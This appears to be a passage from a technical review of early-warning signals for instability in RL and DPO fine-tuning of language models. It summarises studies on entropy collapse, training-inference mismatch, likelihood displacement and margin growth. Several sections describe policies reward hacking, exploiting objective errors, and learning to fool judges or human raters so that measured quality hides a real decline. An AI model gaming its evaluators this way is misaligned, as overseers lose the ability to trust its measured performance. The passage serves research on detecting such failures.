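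The policy's entropy fell by 62% between steps 50 and 200, but pass@10 was already falling then, so the drop gave no advance warning. Low entropy at step 10 did give warning. At that step, the lowest entropy among five test problems averaged 0.018 nats for the most heavily fine-tuned policies and 0.078 nats for the least. Across all 15 runs, this reading had a rank correlation of 0.82 with peak pass@10. The correlation can be evidence of warning because pass@10 was not evaluated until step 50. But all 15 runs used one small model, and the length of fine-tuning may affect learning in other ways.

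Entropy worked less well as an alarm. Aphale and Liu suggest treating a starting entropy below 0.18 nats as risky, then stopping a run if its entropy halves between steps 10 and 150. They set both thresholds on these same Qwen runs. With the seed they used, the first rule flagged the checkpoint with 1.9 epochs, which had the second-best peak, and neither rule flagged the one with 3.8 epochs, which had the second-worst. The second rule flagged the policy with 5.8 epochs, but only at step 150, 100 steps after its peak. Stopping there saves 62.5% of the planned computation but doesn't prevent the decline.

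The same recipe did not harm DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in this way. Longer fine-tuning cut its entropy from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but its peak pass@10 stayed between 0.861 and 0.891. The model started with a pass@1 of at least 0.351, more than four times the level at which most groups of eight samples get identical rewards. Low entropy is therefore most worrying when the success rate is also low.

Raising entropy artificially didn't rescue the collapsed checkpoint either. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on every token, produced the lowest peak pass@10 in the study, 0.214. Aphale and Liu think the extra probability went to irrelevant tokens. But before reinforcement learning, the same checkpoint had the highest pass@1 they measured, 0.600. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation, so the cause of this single failure remains unclear.

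The differences also look smaller in a more thorough evaluation after training, which used 128 samples per problem. Final pass@10 was 0.597 for the policy with the shortest fine-tuning and 0.553 for the one with the longest. All five Qwen policies did worse than before reinforcement learning, including the one that started with the most entropy.

### The training-inference mismatch

Reinforcement learning systems commonly run the policy in two programs. One is built to generate answers quickly, and the other computes the gradients. They round numbers differently, so the same weights produce slightly different probabilities. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues compute the ratio of the two probabilities for every generated token:

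$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(\text{token})}$$

For each token, $\rho$ is the probability during training divided by the probability during generation. A token with probability 0.50 during generation and 0.49 during training has a ratio of 0.98. The mismatch at a training step is the standard deviation of $\rho$ over all tokens. If the generation and training programs agreed exactly, every ratio would be 1 and the mismatch would be zero. In a simulation, rounding to a common 16-bit number format produced a spread of 0.005. In the main experiments, the mismatch started at about 0.014.

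The mismatch affects learning because one program picks the tokens while the update treats them as if the other had picked them. Tokens that the generating program favours turn up too often. In effect, this adds a term to the training objective:

$$\Delta J \approx \sum \mathrm{Cov}\big(X,\ \rho^{-1}\big)$$

where $X$ is a token's contribution to the intended objective and the sum runs over all tokens. The policy can raise this term without giving better answers, by moving towards tokens on which the programs disagree in the right direction. That widens the disagreement, which in turn makes the extra term larger. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking, because the policy exploits the numerical error in the objective and not a flaw in the reward.

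The test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a few of many subnetworks ("experts") run for each token. A small rounding difference can switch a token to different experts and change its probability considerably. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 128 mathematics problems and then went through four updates. The rewards were verifiable, and the external quality metric was accuracy on AIME24, a set of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

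One experiment multiplied each token's contribution by $\rho$, up to a cap. This correction, called truncated importance sampling, removes much of the bias from the objective without changing either program. Entropy fell more slowly and AIME24 accuracy improved. The mismatch also grew more slowly, but it still grew, so the correction had not removed every cause.

Dong and colleagues tested this more directly by introducing the suspected fault into a stable setup. They changed the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1. Weights of 1.2, 2 and 3 all made the mismatch grow, and larger weights made it grow faster. Accuracy declined and did not recover. Setting the weight to zero also made the mismatch grow, but random weights that averaged 1 did not. The growth therefore seems to come from a consistent bias rather than from random noise of similar size. The experiment is good evidence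 that distorted weights cause both the growing mismatch and the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the mismatch itself causes the loss.

The evidence on timing comes from these sabotaged runs, where the mismatch had visibly increased early on while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal. When training collapsed, all three were abnormal. Dong and colleagues compare the mismatch only with other training signals. They don't report how many steps passed between its rise and the fall in AIME24 accuracy, so its lead time over that fall is unknown.

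Entropy fell in the ordinary GRPO run but surged in runs with the injected fault. An alarm triggered only by falling entropy would miss the second kind of failure.

The mismatch also needs a separate baseline for each type of model. Over the same range of steps, it rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the mixture-of-experts model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a 7-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. An alarm set at a 50% increase would go off for the first model but not the second.

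Returning to an earlier checkpoint after a warning signal appears may not prevent collapse. Dong and colleagues found that neither doing this nor changing the training data prevented it. A team would have to remove the cause, for example by correcting the objective or making the two programs' computations match more closely.

### Failures in a few tokens

A standard deviation over millions of tokens can miss a failure that starts with a single token. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan on a model for text, images and sound, describes such failures in reinforcement learning on image questions. In these failures, the generating program gave one token a probability above 0.4, while the training program gave it about 0.01. For the other tokens in the answer, the two probabilities differed by around 0.001. The mismatched token was noise that the policy would normally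 almost never produce, and everything after it became unreliable.

Training on some of these garbled answers made similar tokens more likely in the next batch. Entropy, gradient norm and mismatch rose together, and the reward eventually fell. Meituan's team tried truncated importance sampling and a related correction, but these only delayed the surge in entropy by a few steps.

An average can easily hide the problem. The bad token has a ratio of $0.01/0.4 = 0.025$, but in an answer of 1,000 tokens whose other ratios are all 1, the geometric mean is still 0.996. The standard deviation isn't much more sensitive. If one token in 10,000 were this far off, it would rise only from 0.0142 to about 0.0172.

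*LongCat-Next* instead counts the answers in each batch that contain at least one token whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.4. Its team discards any answer with a difference above a chosen limit, along with answers whose entropy is unusually high for the batch. With these filters, training continues normally while the underlying fault gets worse, so the number of discarded answers could serve as a signal.

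Averages can also hide problems that affect only one type of text. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies agents that call outside tools, such as a search engine. It computes the absolute log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each token, then tracks the 95th percentile separately for text written before and after a tool call. The 95th percentile grew steadily after tool calls, while average loss, reward, entropy and KL remained stable.

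The proposed explanation is that tool outputs create contexts that are unlikely under the reference model. The reference probabilities there are small, so the ratio of policy to reference can become very large, and the variance of the gradient grows with the square of that ratio. If one token in 100 has a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the average squared ratio about doubles, but the average log-ratio rises only from 0 to 0.023. The extreme values stopped growing when the experimenters restricted what the tools could return, which supports this explanation.

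Microsoft describes the experiments as small and short, and does not claim a precise order of events. The experiments give a reason to split the logs by type of text, but they don't show how long before collapse a signal appears. The 95th percentile also ignores the most extreme 5% of tokens, so it would miss the one token in 100 in this example and the even rarer tokens in Meituan's runs. A count of extreme values would detect both.

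### Gradient norm, clip fraction and value error

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues searched PPO's metrics, in runs with a learned reward model, for ones that could replace frequent evaluation by humans or GPT-4. In their collapsed run, perplexity, response length and KL shifted as reward and human judgement diverged. They concluded that such metrics can reveal a serious failure but can't rank two policies of similar quality. On a policy's own samples, perplexity is roughly the exponential of token entropy, so an entropy of 0.4 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.5, and 0.05 nats to 1.05.

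PPO also produces signals of its own. The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose probability has changed by more than the clipping limit $\epsilon$ since the policy generated them. In the code printed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is

$$\text{clip fraction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\left|\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(i)} - 1\right| > \epsilon\,\right]$$

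for $N$ tokens, with $\epsilon$ at 0.2. A token that goes from 0.10 to 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3 and counts as clipped. This code counts it even if its advantage is negative, although PPO's rule then leaves the gradient in place to bring the probability back down. On the first update after generation every ratio is 1, so a run that makes only one update per batch always has a clip fraction of zero.

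The normal clip fraction depends heavily on the algorithm. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, ordinary token-level clipping affected 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens. A variant that clips whole answers had clip fractions of 9% to 15%, yet was more stable. Tighter token-level clipping also made the mismatch grow faster, which complicates the idea that clipping protects a run.

High clip fractions do accompany training problems. *R³L* (2026) reports a clip fraction of 30% and a gradient norm above 400 in a GRPO run on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment. The gradient spike came at around step 190, just as the collapse began, so it could have triggered an automatic stop but came too late to prevent the failure. An alarm on gradient norm also needs a lower limit, since the policy trained on rubrics stopped learning with a norm of 0.003.

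In RLHF on Llama3-8B, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) found high clip fractions alongside fast early reward gains and longer answers, especially with a weak KL penalty or none. In these runs, the clip fraction may reflect how aggressively the policy is optimising. The same study traces some collapses to training too many times on the same answers, a setting that a team can check before the run starts. GRPO runs became unstable at about eight passes over each batch. Four passes were safe on their own but could lead to collapse when the answers were also out of date for other reasons.

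The value model gives PPO another possible warning. It learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s_t) - \hat R_t)^2\big]$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the reward it expects after the first $t$ tokens and $\hat R_t$ is the return that training uses as the target. *DVPO* (2025) describes how errors here can destabilise a run. Noisy rewards make the targets vary widely, the value model's gradients then vary widely too, and its unreliable predictions distort the advantages that train the policy. The error can also rise for a harmless reason, when the policy starts to write a new kind of answer and the value model needs time to catch up.

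Value error can be low even when training is failing. *DVPO* tested a cautious method that uses the lowest of several value predictions. The method stabilized the training loss, but the predictions clustered near their lower bound. Value error should also fall if the policy writes the same answer every time, because a constant reward is easy to predict.

### What carries over to learned reward models

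The findings on identical groups, excessive fine-tuning and training-inference mismatch come mostly from training with verifiable rewards. The mismatch finding should apply most directly to RLHF, because the mismatch arises between two programs that compute token probabilities, regardless of the reward's source. But the clearest growth in mismatch so far occurred in a mixture-of-experts model over hundreds of updates, so the mismatch may never become large enough to matter in a short RLHF run on a dense model.

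The loss of gradient would look different with a learned reward model, because its scores are continuous and the answers in a group will rarely get exactly the same reward. Suppose four near-identical answers score 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02. Their standard deviation is about 0.007, and GRPO turns these trivial differences into advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The gradient then follows noise in the reward model instead of vanishing. A count of groups with identical rewards would stay at zero, so a team using GRPO for RLHF should log each group's standard deviation before normalisation. Standard PPO has no groups to monitor, but a team can sample several answers to a few fixed prompts at each checkpoint.

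The spread of rewards across a batch is a poor substitute, because it mixes differences between answers with those between prompts. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), which trains with PPO on preferences, logs this spread along with KL, entropy and the step-to-step change in the PPO objective. It finds that optimisation can be smoother even when reward scores are more spread out, and attributes the spread to variation in the reward model's scores, not to unstable updates.

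Unbounded reward scores are a cause of collapse in RLHF that verifiable rewards mostly avoid. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can give scores of any size, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that noisy or extreme scores can make training unstable. In a GRPO group, one extreme score inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. If seven answers score between 0 and 1 and the eighth scores 50, the seven all get advantages of about −0.4, and the policy learns almost nothing about which of them is best. Logging the highest score in each batch would reveal such an outlier immediately.

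The quality of the reward model may matter more than any stabilising technique. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model needed several techniques to delay collapse, including limits on extreme rewards and a way of averaging the loss that kept answers from growing too long. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without them, and leaving them out gave equal or slightly better results. The two experiments also used different policies, so the larger reward model may not fully explain the difference.

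## What warns of trouble in DPO?

The most useful number in a standard DPO log is the implicit reward of the chosen answers, read separately from the margin. It can fall a long way while the loss, the margin and the preference accuracy all improve. A fall doesn't prove that the policy has got worse, because the lost probability may have gone to equally good answers. A team has to sample new text from a checkpoint to find out. The main experiments on DPO don't measure how many steps pass between a fall in the chosen reward and a fall in quality, so the warning's lead time is unknown.

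### What an offline run can still measure

Standard offline DPO generates no text, so a team can't track the length, repetition or entropy of new answers. It also has no value function, no clip fraction, and no separate reward model to check with an ensemble or an outlier detector. There is no training-inference mismatch to monitor either, because only one program computes token probabilities.

von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide, lists what the TRL library logs for DPO instead. The log contains the mean implicit reward of the chosen answers, the same mean for the rejected answers, the margin between them, and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward. Computed on pairs kept out of training, that share is the held-out preference accuracy. The guide's advice is that the margin should rise and the accuracy should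 approach 1. Both trends show that the policy is learning to rank the answers in the dataset, which is a different skill from writing good ones.

Measuring drift takes more work, because estimating KL requires answers from the current policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use a substitute that needs no sampling. If the reference model has already trained on the chosen answers, it produces answers much like them, and then

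$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

A mean chosen reward of −2 with $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to a drift of about 20 nats from the reference model. This drift is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, whereas the usual measure is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. It measures how much probability the reference model's answers have lost under the policy, but not which answers gained it.

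### How a good loss can hide a bad trend

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of a chosen answer by 20 and that of the rejected answer by 60. The implicit rewards are −2 and −6, so the margin is 4 and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-4})$, about 0.018. The loss is low and the pair counts as correct in the preference accuracy, but the chosen answer has become $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times less likely. The loss would have been the same if the log-probability of the chosen answer had risen by 10 and that of the rejected answer had fallen by 30.

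A large drop in an answer's total probability is less alarming when the answer is long. Spread over 200 tokens, a drop of 20 nats in log-probability makes each token about 10% less likely on average, and the policy may still write something very similar. Over a five-token refusal, the same drop cuts each token's probability to about 2% of its former value on average. Log-probabilities are therefore easier to interpret when logged per token, especially when answers differ a lot in length.

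DPO tends to lower the probability of the rejected answer instead of raising that of the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces this to the logarithm in the loss. Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.011, and an update moves 0.01 from the rejected answer to the chosen one. The chosen answer's log-probability rises by 0.02, while the rejected answer's falls by 2.4. Nearly all the improvement in the loss comes from the rejected answer, and driving its probability towards zero can lower the loss even if the chosen answer also becomes less likely.

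Later work has confirmed the pattern and added some detail about its timing. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a model that handles images and text. The chosen reward under DPO declined markedly after step 1,000 and ended near +2, while the rejected reward ended near −25. The decline in the chosen reward is not visible from the margin of 27 between them.

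At +2, though, the chosen answers in that run were still more likely than under the reference model. The decline from the peak still deserves attention. An alarm for a negative chosen reward would not have gone off, but one for a sustained decline would have. Neither study shows which alarm better predicts a loss of quality.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, so other answers gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected answers lose. In the wine-stain example, the gain could go to a harmless rewording of the correct steps or to bad advice, such as using hot water. The preference data contain no information about answers outside the pairs, and the DPO loss doesn't constrain them directly.

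Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons between the first and second answers, and each answer is preferred once. Splitting the probability evenly between those two answers minimises the loss. Putting nearly all of it on the third answer, which no labeller saw, also minimises the loss, provided the first two stay equally likely. They also trained small networks on a toy task with one preference pair, using DPO and two related methods, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data.

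During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment applied DPO to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and used one-token answers. They ran it on three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, after first fine-tuning them. The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to an average low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Long answers and conflicting examples can't explain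 this result, because the experiment had neither.

The explanation is that each token has a vector, and a DPO update favours tokens whose vectors point along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. "No" and "Never" share most of their negative meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes that shared meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes". *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a related explanation and reports that an update on one pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one. If effects spread between similar answers in this way, lowering the probability of a rejected answer may also lower the probability of a chosen answer that resembles it.

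### Flagging risky pairs before training

The same reasoning gives a warning that a team can compute before the first update. Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors along each answer and compare the sums. With $h_k$ the hidden embedding just before token $k$, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_k^{w},\ \sum_{k} h_k^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_{k} h_k^{w} \Big\rVert^2$$

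where $w$ marks the chosen answer and $l$ the rejected one. Suppose the chosen sum is $(3,0)$. A rejected answer whose sum is $(4,1)$ gives a score of $12 - 9 = 3$, and one whose sum is $(1,3)$ gives $3 - 9 = -6$. The first pair carries more risk of displacement because the two answers point in nearly the same direction. Scoring a dataset takes a single forward pass over it.

To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets. They took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each subset. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the severity of displacement perfectly across the models. The highest-scoring subsets produced a severe fall in the chosen log-probability, and the lowest-scoring ones a rise. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, didn't predict displacement.

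A second experiment linked displacement to how often models refuse unsafe prompts. Two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a safety benchmark, and a judge model labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the policy to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the result.

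Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores mitigated the damage. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the chosen answer's probability, also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering raised them further. Filtering still worked when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept, so this remedy can require discarding most of the dataset.

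The score identifies a risky dataset but not when the damage starts during a run. The length adjustment matters because hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a long rejected answer gets a high raw score just by adding more terms.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report displacement, in which the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fall, and proposes losses designed to prevent it. But Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has improved models despite it.

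### Quality peaks while the loss keeps improving

The 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues support that view and show its limit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three objectives. Besides DPO, they used IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. As an external measure of quality, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

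Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, as in Gao's experiments with a separate reward model. With small values of $\beta$, which allow more drift from the reference model, most runs did best within the first 25% of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept growing. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the exact peak is uncertain. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

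Gao's formula for PPO also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well, so the evidence for Gao's formula in particular is weak.

Neither preference accuracy nor loss was a useful indicator of win rate. In DPO and SLiC runs, accuracy had little or no correlation with quality. IPO runs showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The chosen reward was a more useful indicator. As the drift estimated from the chosen answers increased, win rate first rose and then fell. Some loss of probability therefore accompanies learning, and the turning point is as hard to predict as it is for KL.

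More recent work gives further reasons to distrust the validation numbers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar pairs may therefore reflect the policy's ability to rank answers more than its ability to write them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also rejects validation loss as a reliable stopping rule, because the loss is only loosely related to the quality of generated answers.

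Answer length is more informative once a team samples new text. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO policies wrote longer and longer answers while their win rates stopped improving. Von Csefalvay claims that changes in length often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures, but he offers no runs as evidence and is describing PPO and GRPO. In the Pythia study, length alone predicted an answer's implicit reward best for small models and tight KL budgets. Overoptimisation was worst with wide budgets, so a strong link between length and implicit reward is a poor warning sign of it.

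### Margins that never stop growing

The DPO loss always falls when the margin grows, so a large margin isn't in itself a sign of failure. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) explains that this property of the loss inflates the implicit rewards and weakens the pull towards the reference model. The paper gives this as one reason why DPO often becomes unstable over several passes through the data and needs early stopping.

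Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out how fast the growth should be. They reduce training to one prompt with two possible answers and write $\Delta$ for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. After training time $t$,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DPO}}(t) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t) \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{IPO}}(t) \to \frac{1}{2\tau}$$

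where $\tau$ is IPO's regularisation strength. Training ten times as long adds 2.3 to DPO's margin as the log reports it, after multiplication by $\beta$. The curve flattens but has no upper limit. IPO settles at its target. The researchers found both shapes in five families of models, after fitting a calibration constant to match the theory's time scale.

Label noise changes this prediction. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, DPO's margin settles at

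$$\Delta^*_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 5% wrong labels, the logged margin levels off at 2.9. A plateau can therefore be the correct result for noisy data, although von Csefalvay treats an early plateau as a sign that learning has stopped. The formula averages over the noise, so a model that memorises individual wrong labels can exceed this limit. If the team has a fair estimate of the label error rate $\varepsilon$, a margin well above the limit could be a hint of memorisation.

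Cho and colleagues set a separate target for each pair of answers, based on how many people voted for each answer. They estimate the true preference for the first answer as $(v_1 + c)/(v_1 + v_2 + 2c)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the first and second answers and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$, a vote of 101 to 9 gives 0.91 and a vote of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. Training towards these probabilities implies margins of about 2.3 and 0.06, whereas standard DPO pushes both margins upwards without limit.

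On a 7B LLaMA model, standard DPO won only 42% of comparisons with the supervised model it started from, while the version with vote targets won 52%. On Pythia 2.8B, the difference was within the margin of error, at 52.9% and 53.4%. Vote targets can help when standard DPO damages the policy, but these figures don't show that the size of the margin caused the damage.

A margin can also mislead about individual pairs. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a pair with a large margin whose label looked almost reversed, and another with a small margin whose rejected answer was clearly worse. The examples are hand-picked, but they are a reason not to use the margin to judge data quality.

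### When the chosen reward stays flat and a task still fails

Yuan (2026) shows in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* that even the chosen reward can miss serious damage. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using eight random seeds and an analysis plan fixed beforehand. The DPO loss used the average log-probability per token, and a supervised term on the chosen answers was added. More than 96% of the margin came from suppressing rejected answers. The chosen reward stayed almost flat, as expected with the supervised term.

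Accuracy on three tasks nevertheless changed by very different amounts.

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in log-probability of the correct answer (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a filing | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Writing a structured tool call | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Choosing one of five category labels | −30 | −1.47 |

Most of the decline in performance on the labelling task came as the margin rose from 1 to 3, well before it reached its final value of about 7. An alarm set at a margin of 1 would have gone off in time, but it would also have gone off in almost any DPO run, because the DPO loss is still 0.31 at that margin. Performance on the extraction task barely declined in the same runs.

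The last column of the table suggests a better signal, the log-probability of correct answers to tasks outside the preference data. A team can track it without sampling. In Yuan's experiment, the three tasks ranked the same by loss of log-probability as by loss of accuracy. The losses were not proportional, though. The tool-call task lost more than two-thirds as much log-probability as the labelling task but only about an eighth as much accuracy. Three tasks on one small model can't establish a threshold, and Yuan did not do a comparison run without the supervised term.

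The study also shows two measurement problems. The final margin was about 7 with the compressed 4-bit weights used in training but about 3 on the uncompressed model, so a threshold from one setup can fail in another. Scoring can also make a model appear to have collapsed when it hasn't. At a margin of about 3, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact string matching but 98.8% when "1" was accepted as equivalent to "Item 1". With the stricter scorer, a monitor would have appeared to predict a failure that never happened.

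### Adding uncertainty to DPO

Uncertainty estimates can make DPO more cautious, but they don't automatically warn of trouble. If a frozen reward model estimates uncertainty for the answers in a fixed dataset, those estimates don't change during training. They can identify doubtful pairs beforehand, but detecting drift during training would require computing them on newly sampled answers.

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, use it to alter the loss. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward and $u$ for the uncertainty, their first version replaces the margin with

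$$\hat r_w - \hat r_l + u_w - u_l$$

If the chosen answer's uncertainty is 1 higher than the rejected answer's and their implicit rewards are equal, the weight on the update falls from 0.50 to 0.27. But if both answers are equally uncertain, the two uncertainty terms cancel, and the loss is the same as if the pair were certain.

Their preferred version avoids this by multiplying each implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ here sets the strength of the correction. When both answers have the same uncertainty, the factor acts like a larger $\beta$. A factor of 2 turns a $\beta$ of 0.1 into 0.2 for that pair, so the policy reaches the same loss with half as much drift. In tests with GPT-2 Medium on Anthropic's dialogues, the penalised methods did better than plain DPO overall and on prompts whose training answers were uncertain. GPT-2 Medium is a small, old model, so the size of the benefit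 may differ in larger, newer models.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, builds in caution by combining several policies. It divides the preference data into separate parts and trains a policy on each with a lightweight adapter. An answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it, after a correction for each prompt, so an answer that only one policy favours is unlikely to appear. PEPO improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, although its theoretical guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers.

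PEPO's acceptance rate could also serve as a warning signal. PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. Ignoring the correction, suppose two policies give two possible answers probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). The lower probabilities for each answer, 0.6 and 0.3, add up to 0.9, so PEPO accepts 90% of its draws. If the policies give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it accepts only 20%. A falling acceptance rate across checkpoints would show that the policies increasingly disagree. Barla and colleagues use the rate for generation and don't test it as a warning. The rate also wouldn't reveal an error that all the policies learned from the same labellers.

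### A clinical study with striking loss curves

In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) report unusual loss curves for both DPO and PPO. They trained models to answer medical exam questions in free text. For DPO, they used the correct option as the chosen answer and a random wrong option as the rejected one.

The DPO loss fell to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B near step 400, then rose to a plateau. Phi-3-mini ended with 60% exact matches, compared with 68% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and Qwen ended with 63%, compared with 77.5%. Tanna and Jindal interpret the dip in loss as early reward hacking followed by mode collapse, in which a model settles on a few kinds of answer.

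The evidence for that interpretation is weak. A loss of 0.030 corresponds to a margin of about 3.5, which isn't surprising when random wrong options make the pairs easy to tell apart. Each DPO result comes from one seed. The study also reports no accuracy at step 400, so it doesn't show whether quality fell before or after the dip. A third model, Llama-3.2-3B, had more exact matches after DPO, 64% against 57%, but slightly less word overlap with the correct answers. The study doesn't describe that model's loss curve, so it can't show whether the dip distinguishes bad runs from good ones.

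The PPO loss passed 28.9 by step 31 in all four configurations. Tanna and Jindal blame the value model, which had to divide each answer's single score among its tokens. They trained on one GPU with a batch size of 1, and they limit their conclusion to that setup. The PPO runs also used a different reward from the DPO runs, so the two step counts can't be used to tell which method gives earlier warning. The loss made the breakdown obvious, and they don't report whether answer quality fell later.

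### Signals for each failure

Sampling from every checkpoint restores many of the signals that offline DPO lacks. The last column below shows how PPO's text-based signals apply to these samples, but the signals' lead time in DPO is mostly unmeasured.

| Failure | PPO | Standard offline DPO | DPO with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation or reward hacking | KL, reward-model uncertainty, latent outliers, gap to a held-out reward model | Falling chosen reward, as a reason to sample | KL on new text, plus uncertainty, outliers and scores from a separate reward model |
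| Likelihood displacement | No direct equivalent, since PPO has no fixed chosen answers | CHES before training, then chosen log-probability per token | The offline signals, plus the share of new answers that refuse or reverse their meaning |
| Damage to other tasks | Accuracy on sampled answers, log-probability of known correct answers | Log-probability of known correct answers | Both of the PPO signals |
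| Exploiting length | Answer length, reward gain within length buckets | Length differences between chosen and rejected answers, as a risk only | Answer length, quality compared at equal length |
| Loss of variety | Token entropy, distinct-$n$, similarity of answers to one prompt | No direct measure of what the policy writes | The same text measures as in PPO |
| Unstable optimisation | Gradient norm, clip fraction, value error, training-inference mismatch | Gradient norm, jumps in loss or implicit rewards | The offline signals, plus garbled text in samples |

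## How can evaluator gaming be noticed when the evaluator is the measure?

If a policy learns to exploit the judge or human raters who measure its quality, measured quality doesn't fall, even if actual quality does. Lead time is then undefined, because there is no measured fall for an alarm to precede. A team can notice the problem only by checking the evaluator against something the policy hasn't learned to exploit, such as edited copies of the policy's answers, a different kind of judge, or a small set of careful human ratings.

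Suppose an evaluator approves or rejects each answer. Its approval rate is

$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers it approves, and $f$ the share of wrong answers it approves, known as the false positive rate. With $c = 0.5$, $t = 0.75$ and $f = 0.41$, the approval rate is 58%. Now let training lower $c$ to 0.4 and raise $f$ to 0.65. The approval rate climbs to 69%, although the policy now gets fewer answers right.

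### When human raters approve more wrong answers

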